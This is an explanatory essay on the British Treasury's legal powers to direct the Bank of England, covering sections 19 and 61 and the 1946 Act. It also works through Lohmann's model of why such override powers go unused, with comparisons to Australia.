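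McIntosh confirmed that extreme financial circumstances would count as economic ones, so the collapse of Britain's financial services industry could meet the test. He would not go further, saying that nobody can predict or define such events in advance. Salib and Ghazaleh suggest comparing the test to insurance regulation, which tests firms against the sort of disaster expected once in 200 years. Taken literally, that standard would have allowed one or two uses since the Bank was founded in 1694.

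An amendment to delete the word "extreme" came before the Commons on 22 January 1998, grouped with several others. Hansard (1998) records a long debate about jobs and exchange rates in which the minister, Alistair Darling, never addressed that amendment. Without the word, the condition would have meant very little, since there are always economic circumstances of some kind. But the Conservative David Heathcoat-Amory pointed to a real gap. If a moderate rise in oil prices pushed up inflation, the Bank might have to raise rates and put people out of work, and the emergency clause would not help. Darling replied that the committee could take growth and employment into account when deciding how quickly to bring inflation back to target.

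The trigger also leaves out a case that many people would want an override to cover. The government could not use section 19 to reverse a wildly mistaken rate rise in calm times, at least until the rise had caused an emergency. Bank of England records show that the Governor argued at a meeting in May 1997 that people could judge from inflation figures whether the Bank was doing well, and that a government would find it hard to act against a Bank with satisfactory results. Sir David Scholey then imagined the Bank's members of the new committee wanting to raise rates by 3 percentage points and the government finding this ridiculous.

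Even in an emergency, the circumstances must *require* a direction. Peston's worst fear was a depression like that of the 1930s, but he could not believe the committee would have to be overruled before it responded sensibly. If he was right, the test is stricter than the word "extreme" suggests, because it is met only if there is a disaster and the Bank handles it badly.

### Three later crises

No minister or court has ruled on whether later crises met the test, but the circumstances in 2008, 2020 and 2022 were at least arguably extreme. It seems much harder to show that they required a direction, because the Bank was already acting each time.

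In the autumn of 2008 several large British banks were close to failure, a situation similar to McIntosh's example. But the committee cut Bank Rate from 5 per cent at the start of October to 2 per cent in December without any order. The Chancellor's main difficulty with the Bank concerned emergency lending to banks, which fell outside section 19 because it was not monetary policy. Salib and Ghazaleh know of no evidence that ministers considered using the section.

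The government may have come closest to using the power in March 2020, when it was about to shut much of the economy to slow the spread of Covid-19. Dominic Cummings, then the Prime Minister's adviser, later told MPs that officials had worried about investors refusing to lend, and about having to find "emergency powers to tell the Bank of England to buy the debt". The Chancellor denied that he or Treasury officials had attended meetings about using the power of direction, and the Governor, Andrew Bailey, said he had heard no discussion of it. Both accounts may be true, because officials could have worried about a bond crisis without planning an order. The Bank itself decided to greatly expand its purchases of government bonds.

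If the Bank had refused, a direction might have been justified. But under current law, an order to buy debt directly from the government could breach a separate ban on the Bank financing government deficits. One exception to the ban covers action in pursuit of the section 11 objectives. Because a direction suspends section 11, the Treasury would probably have to rely on other exceptions, which let the Bank buy government bonds from investors and maintain the government's overdraft.

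The 2022 crisis began on 23 September, when the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The price of British government bonds, called gilts, fell so fast that pension funds had to sell them to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank bought gilts from 28 September to 14 October. Its purpose was to protect financial stability, not to conduct monetary policy, so it is doubtful whether the Treasury could have used section 19 to order the purchases.

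The Treasury could instead have tried to direct the Bank to hold down interest rates, relying on an emergency that its own budget had caused. The wording of section 19 does not forbid this, but the case looks more like 1992 than the Gulf War, and the direction would have been very hard to defend in Parliament.

### What a court could review

The test under section 19 is whether the Treasury is satisfied that extreme circumstances require a direction, not whether the circumstances are in fact extreme. Salib and Ghazaleh therefore expect a court to be reluctant to replace the Treasury's view with its own. This is their legal opinion, since no court has ever had to interpret the section.

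Courts can still intervene, though they are slow to do so. In 1976 a minister who was "satisfied" that the council in Tameside was acting unreasonably directed it to go ahead with a plan for comprehensive schools. The country's highest court ruled against the minister. The judges accepted that weighing the facts was the minister's job, but held that a court could check whether the facts existed and whether the minister had considered them properly.

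On that approach, a court could probably strike down an order if the Treasury had not consulted the Governor, or had considered the public interest but never asked whether the circumstances were extreme. It could also decide whether a direction concerned monetary policy, a term the Act leaves undefined. It would be much less likely to rule that a recession was too mild to count as extreme. The statement that McIntosh promised could matter, because the challenger's case would be much easier if the Chancellor's only stated reason were an approaching election or unpopular mortgage bills.

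Timing would favor the government. An order lasts three months at most, so without an urgent hearing the court might not rule until after the order had expired. Salib and Skinner presume that if the Bank broke the law by refusing to obey a valid direction, the Treasury would ask the High Court for an injunction ordering it to comply.

### Calls to use the power

A Chancellor can use section 19 only in an emergency and by public order, and in most months of the year must also win votes in both Houses within four weeks. Some critics of the Bank think the section makes its independence a fiction. Tax Research UK's *Bank of England independence is just a charade* (2020), a blog post repeating an argument from 2015, claimed that the government could suspend independence at any time, which leaves out these conditions.

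In October 2022, when mortgage rates were rising sharply, the same blog called for the government to use the power. Thérèse Coffey, then Deputy Prime Minister, had been telling interviewers that the Bank set interest rates. Tax Research UK's *The government can set interest rates in the situation* (2022) replied that ministers could set them under section 19, and that millions of households faced mortgage bills they could not afford.

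The blog was right that ministers have a power to direct the Bank, which they either choose not to use or believe they can't use because its conditions are not met. But rate rises are supposed to raise mortgage bills. If higher bills counted as extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury could override the Bank whenever it raised rates sharply. An order also wouldn't have helped most borrowers much, since a three-month cut barely moves two-year fixed rates.

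If any British party or leading politician called for the use of section 19 in 2025 or 2026, the call did not become prominent. The Bank's independence was in dispute, however. Tucker (2026), in *'Captured by crypto'*, reported fears that Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, threatened it. A crossbench peer wanted new powers to block a Trump-style attempt to gain influence at the top of the Bank, a concern more about appointments than directions.

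In September 2026 MPs opened an inquiry into whether the whole arrangement still works. The Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026) noted that inflation had averaged 2.5 per cent since independence, against 7.3 per cent in the previous thirty years, but had been above target for most of the last five years. The Bank told the committee that the core principles should stay, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). It singled out the open letters and the Treasury's yearly setting of its remit as unusual.

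## How Britain replaced a power too blunt to use in the 2008 crisis

Alistair Darling, Chancellor during the financial crisis of 2007–08, disagreed with the Bank of England about emergency loans to banks. He could not use section 19 to override the Bank because it covers only monetary policy. The only power that might have settled the disagreement dated from 1946. Darling took advice on that power but did not use it. In 2012 Parliament gave the Treasury a narrower power for future crises.

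### The 1946 power

Hugh Dalton, the Labour Chancellor who nationalised the Bank, called the *Bank of England Act 1946* "a streamlined Socialist statute" with "a minimum of legal rigmarole". Section 4(1) allows the Treasury to give the Bank any directions it thinks necessary in the public interest, after consulting the Governor. It sets no other conditions, so the Treasury can give a direction when there is no emergency, keep it in force indefinitely, and not tell Parliament or anyone else about it. At first the power covered everything the Bank did, from storing gold to setting interest rates.

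The Governor, Lord Catto, had privately helped shape the bill. Bank Underground's *A balancing act in public ownership* (2026) quotes his aim of "the least possible disturbance to the existing set-up". Salib and Skinner recount that Catto assured his counterpart at the Federal Reserve that directions would concern only financial policy, not the Bank's internal affairs, but the Act contains no such limit. Catto put more weight on the duty to consult the Governor, which Dalton defended as a way to spare a Governor from waking up to an order he thought unwise and had no chance to discuss.

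During the debates of 1945, an MP asked Dalton whether the law on official secrets should apply to directions. Dalton expected to publish most of them but wanted to be able to keep one secret in an "extreme situation", such as a war or serious international tension. But the section permits secrecy in any circumstances, so outsiders can't be certain that no Chancellor has ever issued a direction. George Osborne, Chancellor from 2010, said in 2011 that none of his predecessors had, and Salib and Skinner knew of none as of 2020.

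Such a broad power is also a nuisance to the minister who holds it, because MPs keep asking for it to be used. In 1953 one wanted the Treasury to order the Bank to replace its banknotes faster, so that the Queen's portrait would appear on them in time for the coronation. Others wanted the Treasury to make the Bank publish its Governors' salaries, or to make the Governor give evidence about the 1995 collapse of the merchant bank Barings. A Chancellor who can order the Bank to do anything can't easily reply that the decision belongs to the Bank. Salib and Skinner found that MPs have put much less pressure on the Treasury to use its narrower powers.

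Parliament has since taken three areas out of section 4(1):

- monetary policy, since 1998
- the Bank's work as the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises individual banks and insurers, since 2017
- the Bank's oversight of central counterparties, which guarantee trades between financial firms, and of the depositories that hold securities, a more recent change

The second exception follows an international standard that governments should not interfere with the operational independence of bank supervisors. However, a separate power lets the Treasury stop the Bank from taking supervisory action that would breach Britain's international obligations. Section 4(1) still covers banknotes, gold, measures to protect the financial system as a whole, and emergency lending.

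### Why Darling held back

In the summer of 2007, banks became afraid to lend to one another. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended on such borrowing, turned to the Bank of England for help in September, and its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The Governor, Mervyn King, worried about moral hazard, the risk that banks would take more chances if they expected the Bank to rescue them. MPA's *BoE ‘would have preferred to act covertly’* reported that King agreed to put at least £10 billion into the money markets days after firmly ruling it out.

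Darling thought the Bank had been slow to see what kind of crisis it was. Delay was dangerous because a bank that is merely short of cash may have to sell good assets at bad prices, and the losses can make it insolvent. In a memoir passage that appeared in City A.M.'s *Darling*, he recalled being "so desperate" that he asked officials whether the Treasury could order the Bank to act.

They advised only that it "might be legally possible", but Darling held back because of the likely effect on everyone else. A "public row" with King, he wrote, "would have been disastrous". Already nervous depositors would have learned that the Governor did not think the banks should get the money. The Act allowed Darling to keep the order secret, but the Treasury would have struggled to do so for long. According to City A.M., he also worried about setting a bad precedent.

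Darling didn't try to get rid of King either. King's first term ended in 2008, and the press speculated about whether he would get another. Darling recommended reappointing him, and the Prime Minister, Gordon Brown, agreed "with some reluctance". Partly because of that episode, Parliament later replaced the Governor's renewable five-year term with a single eight-year term.

Osborne agreed with Darling's decision not to overrule the Governor, saying that doing so in the middle of a crisis would have "added to the sense of chaos". In November 2012 he told the Commons that Darling had backed away because the only power he had was "almost nuclear" rather than targeted (Parallel Parliament, *Bank of England Debate*, 2012).

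This explanation is convenient for a Chancellor introducing a more targeted power, and it doesn't quite match Darling's own. A row with King over a narrow order would have been just as public. A narrow power does, however, set a less worrying precedent. In UK Parliament's *Governance at Bank of England too weak says Treasury Committee* (2011), MPs warned that using the 1946 power, a "nuclear weapon", would undermine the Bank's independence "across the board". That was an exaggeration, since the power had not covered interest rates since 1998. But using it to order one loan would have left people wondering which of the Bank's other decisions a Chancellor might override next.

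### What section 61 allows

The replacement depends on an early warning. Under section 58 of the *Financial Services Act 2012*, the Bank must notify the Treasury immediately if it sees a material risk that public funds will be needed, for example to rescue a bank. Chancellors had reason to want this duty in law. In 1984 Nigel Lawson learned of the rescue of Johnson Matthey, a bank that dealt in gold, early on the morning it had to happen, and got the wrong figure for its cost to the public.

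"Public funds" means money that only the Treasury can release. The Bank's own money doesn't count, even though the state owns the Bank. But if the Bank makes a risky loan and the Treasury promises to cover any losses, public funds are at risk.

Section 61 then gives the Treasury two routes to a direction:

1. **After a warning.** The Bank has notified the Treasury of a risk to public funds, and the Treasury is satisfied that a direction is necessary to resolve or reduce a connected "serious threat" to the stability of Britain's financial system.
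2. **After a rescue has begun.** The Treasury has already provided financial assistance. It must be satisfied either that a direction is necessary to deal with the serious threat behind the rescue, or, if it gave the assistance to deal with such a threat, that a direction is necessary to protect the public interest in connection with it.

These conditions are demanding, but the Treasury itself judges whether they are met. The law sets the same "serious threat" test for nationalising a failing bank.

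The list of permitted directions is closed. The Treasury can direct the Bank on:

- financial assistance to one or more financial institutions, beyond the ordinary lending that the Bank offers on its usual terms
- its stabilisation powers, which include selling a failing bank or making the bank's investors and creditors bear its losses
- its powers to put a failed bank into administration

A memorandum between the Treasury and the Bank rules out directions on interest rates, the supervision of firms, the decisions of the Financial Policy Committee (which deals with risks to the whole financial system), and changes to the Bank's published terms for lending. Salib and Skinner point out that the memorandum is not legally binding.

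Suppose a lender with £30 billion of deposits is running out of cash, and the Bank warns the Treasury on a Friday. The Bank believes the lender is insolvent and wants to put it into administration. The Chancellor fears this would start runs on similar lenders on Monday. After consulting the Bank, the Treasury could direct it to lend the firm £5 billion over the weekend.

Under the memorandum, the Bank would make this loan as the Treasury's agent, through a separate company, and the Treasury would cover any losses. If the borrower collapsed anyway and its collateral fetched only £4 billion, the Treasury would lose £1 billion and the Bank nothing. A central bank is supposed to lend only to solvent firms, because ministers should decide whether to spend taxpayers' money on insolvent ones. Sir Paul Tucker, a former Deputy Governor, recalled King describing the agreement on these terms as "the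 most important work we will ever do together".

The Treasury could have vetoed the loan without section 61, because the memorandum requires the Bank of England to get the Treasury's authorisation for any emergency lending to individual firms that goes beyond the Bank's published terms. Section 61 added a power to order an emergency loan.

### Publicity and its exceptions

The Treasury must present a copy of its direction to Parliament as soon as practicable, unless that would be against the public interest. Unlike an order under section 19, the direction doesn't lapse if Parliament fails to approve it. The Bank must also report in writing on how it is complying, and the Treasury must present that report to Parliament on the same terms. The Governor can at least record a disagreement in this official report.

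The memorandum allows publication to be delayed only if it would reveal a support operation that has to stay secret to work. In that case the Treasury must immediately tell, in confidence, the MPs who chair the Treasury Committee and the Public Accounts Committee. Northern Rock shows why the exception exists. King told MPs that the Bank would have preferred to lend to it covertly, and savers who hadn't heard about the loan would have had less reason to queue to withdraw their money.

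Under Dalton's Act, by contrast, a Chancellor can keep a direction secret from every member of Parliament. The newer rule is better, but its strictest part is in the memorandum. The 2012 Act refers only to the public interest, so a Treasury that hid an embarrassing order would be breaking its agreement with the Bank but not necessarily the law.

### A general power or a limited one

By early 2012 nearly everyone involved accepted that the Chancellor should be able to direct the Bank in a crisis. ForexLive's *BOE King Backs Idea of Treasury Having Power To Direct BOE* reported that King did too. They disagreed about how far the power should go. In 2011 the Treasury Committee, chaired by the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie, had asked for a "temporary and limited" power, by which it meant that the Chancellor could use it only in a crisis but could then direct anything the Bank did.

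The Bank's board, the Court, proposed something narrower. UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the Court of the Bank of England's memorandum* (2012) set out the differences, and the Act settled them as follows.

| Question | Treasury Committee | The Bank's Court | 2012 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where should the power be? | In statute | In a memorandum | In statute, with a memorandum for the details |
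| What should trigger it? | A material risk to public funds | That risk and a serious threat to financial stability | Usually both |
| What should it cover? | Everything the Bank does | The Bank's instruments of crisis management | A closed list of crisis measures |

The Committee also wanted the Chancellor to have the power as soon as the Bank issued a warning, before all the important decisions had been made. The Committee got the early warning it wanted, but the Treasury can use the power only if it is satisfied that there is a serious threat.

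The Bank won on scope. In May 2012 Tyrie was still complaining about "strictly circumscribed" powers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services Bill Debate* (2012). Tyrie's Treasury Committee made its best argument in *Financial Services Bill* (2012), which warned that a crisis many years away might need tools that nobody had yet developed.

There is still a good case for the limit. Under a general power, a Chancellor who was rescuing one bank could also have ordered the Bank of England to relax its rules on mortgage lending by every other bank, which might be popular but would have nothing to do with the rescue.

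The crisis of autumn 2022 makes the Committee's worry look more reasonable. If the Bank had refused to buy government bonds, a Treasury order to buy them might not have been on the list, because buying bonds in the open market may not count as financial assistance to institutions.

The Treasury could probably have used Dalton's Act, since the purchases were not monetary policy. Section 61 of the *Financial Services Act 2012* states that it does not limit the 1946 power. So Parliament added a narrow power but kept the blunt one. Salib and Skinner expect the narrow power to make the blunt one harder to justify, because a Chancellor would have to explain why the tool Parliament designed for a crisis was not enough.

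### Easier to use, but still unused

On paper, a Chancellor in Darling's position would now be much better off. The Act lets the Treasury order emergency lending, so lawyers would no longer have to guess whether it can. The Treasury and the Bank have agreed in advance who makes the loan and who bears the loss. The Chancellor could also show investors the terms that exclude interest rates and bank supervision.

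Section 61 might not have solved Darling's problem. The Treasury can use the first route only once the Bank has given its warning, and Darling's complaint was that the Bank had not recognised the danger. A Governor who honestly saw no material risk would not give a warning. The Treasury can use the second route without one, but only after it has provided assistance itself. A drafter could close this gap by letting the Treasury declare the risk to public funds if the Bank has not.

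Darling also could not have used section 61 to make the Bank routinely lend on easier terms, because the power does not cover changes to the Bank's published terms. He would still have had a public row with King. Osborne, whose government introduced the power, later came to doubt how much such laws can do. Looking back on 2022 in The Independent's *Truss’s mini-budget meltdown a ‘self-induced financial crisis’*, he said that ministers can write all sorts of frameworks into legislation, but these will not run smoothly if the people involved don't want them to work.

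There is no public sign that the Treasury has ever used section 61. HM Treasury's *Post Legislative Scrutiny* (2021), a review of how the Act had worked, mentions no direction to the Bank. It does mention both times the Treasury had ordered an investigation into possible failures by a financial regulator, so it would probably have mentioned a direction too.

The bank failures of March 2023 don't seem to have changed this. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in the United States, the Bank of England consulted the Treasury and then used its stabilisation powers to sell the British subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The Treasury could in principle have directed the sale and named the buyer, but the sale needed no taxpayers' money and the Treasury and the Bank appear to have agreed on it, so there was nothing to override. A direction would also have been hard to hide, because the sale was public and the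 exception for covert support would not have applied.

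## Why override powers are almost never used

A central bank that knows roughly when ministers would override it can shift its decision toward their wishes just far enough to prevent an override. This is known as accommodation. The power then influences policy even though the record contains no overrides. The record would look the same if the power were a dead letter, meaning that it remained in law but nobody expected a government to use it.

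### Lohmann's model

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model starts with Rogoff's inflation-averse central banker, who does too little in a recession. Lohmann lets the government override this banker at a cost, c. The cost stands for everything the government loses by using the power, such as votes, investors' confidence, a respected governor or weeks of parliamentary time. Events happen in this order:

1. Workers and firms agree wages, based on the inflation they expect.
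2. A shock, such as a jump in oil prices, threatens jobs.
3. The central bank chooses the inflation rate. (Real banks set an interest rate, but the model skips this step.)
4. The government accepts that inflation rate, or pays c and imposes its own.

Suppose, for example, that expected inflation is fixed at zero for now. Let p be the inflation rate in per cent and e the size of the shock, measured as the inflation rate that would undo all its damage to jobs. The government's loss is p² + (p − e)², where the first term is the harm from inflation and the second is the harm from lost jobs. The bank counts inflation three times as heavily, so its loss is 3p² + (p − e)². The government's loss is smallest when p = e/2, and the bank's when p = e/4.

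The government won't override the bank every time they disagree. At inflation rate p, the government's loss exceeds its minimum by 2(p − e/2)². If the bank delivers inflation of e/4, the excess is e²/8. With c = 2, the government gains from overriding only if e²/8 is more than 2, which requires a shock e larger than 4. The bank can follow its own view on shocks up to that size without being overridden.

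After a larger shock, the bank has to set p = e/2 − 1 so that the government has no more than 2 to gain from an override. Suppose e = 6. The bank would like inflation of 1.5 per cent, which would give the government a loss of 22.5. The government could override and impose its preferred 3 per cent, cutting its loss to 18, or 20 including the 2 that an override adds. So the bank sets inflation at 2 per cent instead. The government's loss is then 20 whether it overrides or not, and it does not override. Giving way raises the bank's loss only from 27 to 28, whereas an override would have raised it to 36.

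The table gives the inflation rate that the bank chooses at three levels of the cost.

| Shock (e) | c = 0 | c = 2 | Prohibitive c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

None of these twelve cases involves an override. With c = 0, the government would reverse any decision it disliked, so the bank does what the government wants from the start and is independent in name only. If shocks never exceed 8, any c above 8 deters every override, and the bank always follows its own view. Japan's government was in roughly this position in 2000, when the central bank refused its request to delay a rate rise.

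### Why the best cost is neither zero nor prohibitive

If overriding the central bank carried no penalty, the government would get exactly the inflation it wants after every shock. But wage bargains depend on the inflation people expect, and people will expect higher inflation if they know the government always gets its way.

In the time-inconsistency problem, only unexpected inflation creates jobs. A strict zero-inflation rule would solve the problem, but *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (Haubrich and Ritter, 1995) shows that such a rule leaves the economy exposed to shocks. In the paper's model, discretion is the better choice in extreme times, when failing to respond would do the most damage.

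To add expectations to the example, let q be the inflation people expected when they agreed wages. Suppose also that the government wants slightly more employment than the economy can sustain. Its loss becomes p² + (p − q − 1 − e)², and the bank's loss changes in the same way. Suppose there is no shock in nine years out of ten. In the tenth, the shock is 8 or −8 with equal chance, where −8 means a boom that calls for lower inflation.

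| | c = 0 | c = 2 | Prohibitive c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation, per cent | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Inflation after a shock of 8, per cent | 5.00 | 3.69 | 2.33 |
| Government's average loss | 5.20 | 4.57 | 5.11 |

If the government can override the bank without penalty, people expect 1 per cent inflation in ordinary years and get it, with no extra jobs. If the penalty is prohibitive, inflation is low but the bank does too little in the bad year. A penalty of 2 leaves the bank free in the nine ordinary years and makes it respond more strongly in the bad one, so the government does better than in either extreme, again without using the override.

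Drafters can deliberately make an override harder by adding steps, such as publication or a vote in Parliament. If they add too few, employers and unions will set wages on the assumption that the government runs monetary policy. If they add too many, the bank will have no reason to take the government's view into account, even in a slump.

Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, state Lohmann's result more generally. If the government can choose both the central banker's preferences and the cost of overriding, the arrangement beats appointing either an independent banker who shares society's preferences or a more conservative one with no override. They find it implausible that any government could choose both so precisely.

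The objection is fair, but the government in the example doesn't need much precision. Any cost between 0.25 and 5 gives it a lower average loss than either extreme. The range would probably be narrower if shocks came in many sizes, because some would always fall close to the point where the bank starts to give in.

Mihov and Sibert's other objection is harder to answer. People must believe that the government would step in during a crisis and stay out the rest of the time, but the government appointed a conservative banker because nobody believed its promises about inflation. Mihov and Sibert also doubt that a law can define the circumstances that justify an override, so an opportunistic government could use the power when times were merely difficult. The British debates about the word "extreme" support this doubt. In Lohmann's model, however, a minister with a minor complaint would lose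 more than they gained by using the power, which restrains the government even if the legal trigger doesn't.

### How an override could still happen

In practice the central bank usually knows more than the government, although in the model both see the shock equally clearly. The BIS notes that a central bank is almost always a centre of economic expertise, and that some governments have nothing comparable.

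Suppose the shock is 6 but ministers think it is 4. They would accept any inflation rate from 1 to 3 per cent, so the bank can deliver its preferred 1.5 without being overridden. The bank therefore has a reason to play down bad news. If ministers instead think the shock is 8, they want 4 per cent and will override anything below 3. A bank that doesn't know about their mistake delivers 2 per cent. Ministers then impose 4, though they would have wanted only 3 had they known the true shock. Published forecasts and regular meetings make both outcomes less likely, which is a practical argument for a duty to consult.

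The bank can also misjudge c, the cost of an override to the government, which is easy to do when no government has ever used the power. If the bank thinks c is 8 when it is really 2, it will deliver 1.5 per cent after a shock of 6, and the government will override it. If it thinks c is only 0.5, it will deliver 2.5 per cent, half a point more than it needed to.

A bank that overestimates how much an override would hurt the government would soon be overridden and learn of its mistake. A bank that underestimates this might never find out, because ministers who are getting more than they could have enforced have no reason to say so. Over the years, it could become much more obedient than the law requires without anyone noticing.

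The last assumption is that a fight with the bank hurts the government. Suppose an override does ministers 2 units of harm in lost confidence and parliamentary time but brings them 3 units of benefit in votes, because voters like to see them stand up to the bank. Ministers then gain 1 unit overall. The bank can't prevent an override by giving way, because even if it delivered exactly the inflation ministers want, they would still gain from finding something to overrule. A legal trigger is more useful in this case than in any other in the model, because political harm no longer deters ministers.

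Politicians would find it hard to know in advance whether they were in this position. Diefenbaker's government may have expected to gain from its quarrel with Coyne, but the public mostly took Coyne's side.

### Other reasons to leave the power alone

Ministers may also leave the power unused even if the bank has never given way to them. The simplest reason is that the two sides usually agree, or disagree too little to bother with a formal procedure. In Britain, for example, the government sets the bank's target and chooses many of the people who pursue it.

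Central banks and politicians do have serious disagreements. The BIS asked 40 central banks about tension with their legislatures between 1990 and 2007. The legislature had passed a special resolution or comment about the bank, or held an extraordinarily heated debate about it, in 28 per cent of the emerging economies and 9 per cent of the industrialised countries. Because the question was about legislatures rather than finance ministers, the answers give only a rough idea of how often a government might have wanted to override its bank.

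#### Resignation and market reaction

An override might alarm investors or lead the governor to resign. Both risks are part of Lohmann's c, the loss a government incurs by overriding the bank, so they explain why c is high rather than offering a different theory. They also help predict when c will be lower. If the governor's reputation protects the bank, a government should find it easier to overrule a governor who is unpopular or has only a few weeks left in office.

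Not every governor will resign after being overruled. In 1991, when people suggested that an incoming government might sack Bernie Fraser, Governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, he said "I won't go just to appease some dickhead minister". *Treasurer must wield power, rein in the RBA*, an opinion column by the journalist Brian Toohey in Pearls and Irritations, quotes the remark. If an overruled governor stays, the government avoids a resignation, but the governor can keep criticising its policy from inside the bank.

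The market reaction could defeat the purpose of the override. Cutting the policy rate from 4 to 3 per cent for 12 months should take about half a point off the rate on a two-year loan. But if the order makes lenders fear inflation and they add three quarters of a point, borrowers pay a quarter of a point more than before. In 2007 Darling was also deterred more by the public reaction than by the law, though the panic he feared was among bank depositors.

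#### Waiting for the shock to pass

In Lohmann's model, a government overrides the bank as soon as it would gain more than c by doing so. A real government might wait a month to see whether oil prices fall. If it overrides first and prices then fall, it will have damaged the bank's standing unnecessarily.

Haubrich and Ritter studied a related choice, in which a government decides each year whether to commit to a rule and can go back on the commitment only at a cost. They found that the option to wait favours whatever arrangement is already in place, and that greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. They also worked out a numerical example of a simpler version, in which commitment is permanent. The government in the example preferred a permanent rule to permanent discretion, but it still put off committing after about 30 per cent of shocks because it could commit later.

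If using the override power does lasting harm, a government should tolerate some shocks that would justify an override in Lohmann's model. A bank that understands this can also concede less to the government than it would in the model.

#### Cheaper substitutes

A minister can put pressure on a central bank without overriding it, by criticising it. Central Banking's *Costello warns RBA on rate increase* reports that Peter Costello, then Australia's Treasurer (finance minister), warned the Reserve Bank against a rate rise. Costello said that because inflation was low, raising rates would go outside the terms on which the government had made the bank independent.

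Jim Chalmers, a later Treasurer, planned to give up the power to override the bank, then decided to keep it. He complained publicly that the bank's interest rates were "smashing the economy". Quiggin (2024), in *Chalmers is more in touch with the economy than the RBA*, found the criticism easy to understand as the self-interest of a government that wanted to survive and was obsessed with the cost of living. Criticism required no order or statement to Parliament, and it did not make Chalmers responsible for choosing a better interest rate.

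Criticism is weaker than an override because the bank can ignore it. It may even make the bank less willing to cut rates, since a cut would look like giving in. But if the minister only wants voters to know whose side the government is on, criticism is enough and has almost no downside.

#### Someone else to blame

A government may also agree with an unpopular rate rise and be glad that someone else has to announce it. Its complaints are then partly for show. It would not use the override even if c were zero, and the bank need not give way. Canada's government found its lack of power over the Bank convenient for years before it fell out with Coyne.

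A minister who takes over monetary policy gets the blame for any later inflation. Toohey presumes that Australian treasurers have not overridden the Reserve Bank because they feared becoming more unpopular than it is. But The Conversation's *Governments have been able to overrule the Reserve Bank for 80 years* argues that the public blames the government for interest rates anyway. If so, ministers lose less by overriding than they think. Both could be partly true, since voters may be annoyed with a government that allows a rate rise but much angrier with one whose own order goes wrong.

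### When Australia came close

Australia has had an override clause since 1945. It goes back to a dispute in the early 1930s, when the government asked the government-owned Commonwealth Bank, then acting as the central bank, to help pay for public works. The bank refused, and the government had no way to compel it.

Under section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act 1959, as it stood until 2024, the Treasurer and the Reserve Bank board had to try to reach agreement if the government and the board disagreed about whether a policy was "directed to the greatest advantage of the people of Australia" (AustLII, *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy*). If they failed, the government could impose its own policy by order, and the Treasurer had 15 sitting days to give both Houses the order and a statement from each side.

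No government has ever issued such an order. Hawkins and Cornish (2024), in *Here's why a second RBA board is significant*, write that governments sometimes considered issuing one, but each time one side backed off or the two sides compromised. Their account deserves some weight because Selwyn Cornish is the Reserve Bank's official historian. However, they do not name the occasions or say how often the bank gave way. If the bank usually did, this looks like Lohmann's accommodation, but if the government usually did, the burden of the procedure was protecting the bank.

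The 1960 dispute is the best documented, and it doesn't fit the model neatly. H. C. Coombs, the Governor, wanted to raise interest rates to restrain inflation, and the Treasurer, Harold Holt, refused. According to Toohey, it was the Reserve Bank that considered using the Act's procedure for resolving differences, but it did not do so. Later in the year Holt accepted the rise. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Annual Report* (1961) confirms that bank interest rates rose in November 1960 as part of the government's special economic measures.

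Toohey counts Holt's refusal as the one time a treasurer used the power, but by his own account nobody started the formal procedure. For months, the refusal alone was enough. The procedure could have helped the bank, because Holt would have had to defend his refusal in Parliament. It is unclear whether that possibility changed his mind, because the economy was also overheating.

Coombs had an easier way to deal with a stubborn treasurer than the formal procedure. Cornish's Reserve Bank of Australia article *HC Coombs* (2022) recounts that when Holt or an earlier treasurer, Arthur Fadden, would not change monetary policy, Coombs took the matter to the Prime Minister, Robert Menzies, and generally got a sympathetic hearing. This worked partly because he and Menzies were friends. A governor without such a friend would have needed the formal procedure more.

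Settling these disputes in private could lead to harmful delays. In 1951, with inflation above 20 per cent, Coombs advised higher interest rates. The government was reluctant and acted only when the balance of payments got worse, and its measures helped to drive the economy into recession. Cornish thinks delays like this meant that the measures were excessive and came too late. The squeeze of 1960 was also severe, and Menzies nearly lost the election the following year. A formal override procedure with a deadline might have settled the matter sooner, though not necessarily in the bank's favour.

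### Telling a deterrent from a dead letter

An override power's lack of use is poor evidence that the power is pointless, though people often treat it as proof. In November 1960, New Zealand's parliament amended its central bank law to reassert ministers' control. *The Reserve Bank* (1960), an editorial in The Press, called the amendment a waste of Parliament's time and noted that no government had used the existing power to direct the bank. The editorial may still have been right about the amendment.

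A 'perfect deterrent would never be used, and neither would a dead letter, so 80 years without an override is not evidence for either explanation. The record becomes slightly informative if deterrents sometimes fail. Suppose that, with a working deterrent, misjudgments cause an override in one year out of a hundred. The chance of going 80 years without an override is then about 45 per cent with a working deterrent and 100 per cent with a dead letter. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance of a working deterrent at about 31 per cent, which is still too high to conclude that the power is a dead letter.

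Better evidence would come from what the bank does.

| Evidence | Working deterrent | Dead letter |
|---|---|---|
| How the bank responds to shocks | More strongly, in proportion, to large ones | In the same proportion to all of them |
| Overriding becomes cheaper for the government | The bank gives more ground | No change |
| Parliament repeals the clause | The bank gives less ground after large shocks | No change |
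| Internal papers from a disputed decision | Officials discuss the clause, then change their proposal | The clause has no effect on the proposal |

The first row follows directly from Lohmann's model. With c = 2, the bank adds a quarter of a point of inflation for each point of shock up to 4, and half a point for each point above that. But a committee can behave in much the same way without an override. Mihov and Sibert modelled a committee of hawks, who always vote for zero inflation, and doves, who want to respond to shocks. New doves vote with the hawks when a shock is small, to build a reputation for toughness. When a shock is large, they vote as they wish, because the reputation is no longer worth the damage from failing to respond. A change in the bank's behaviour after large shocks therefore doesn't by itself show that it fears an override.

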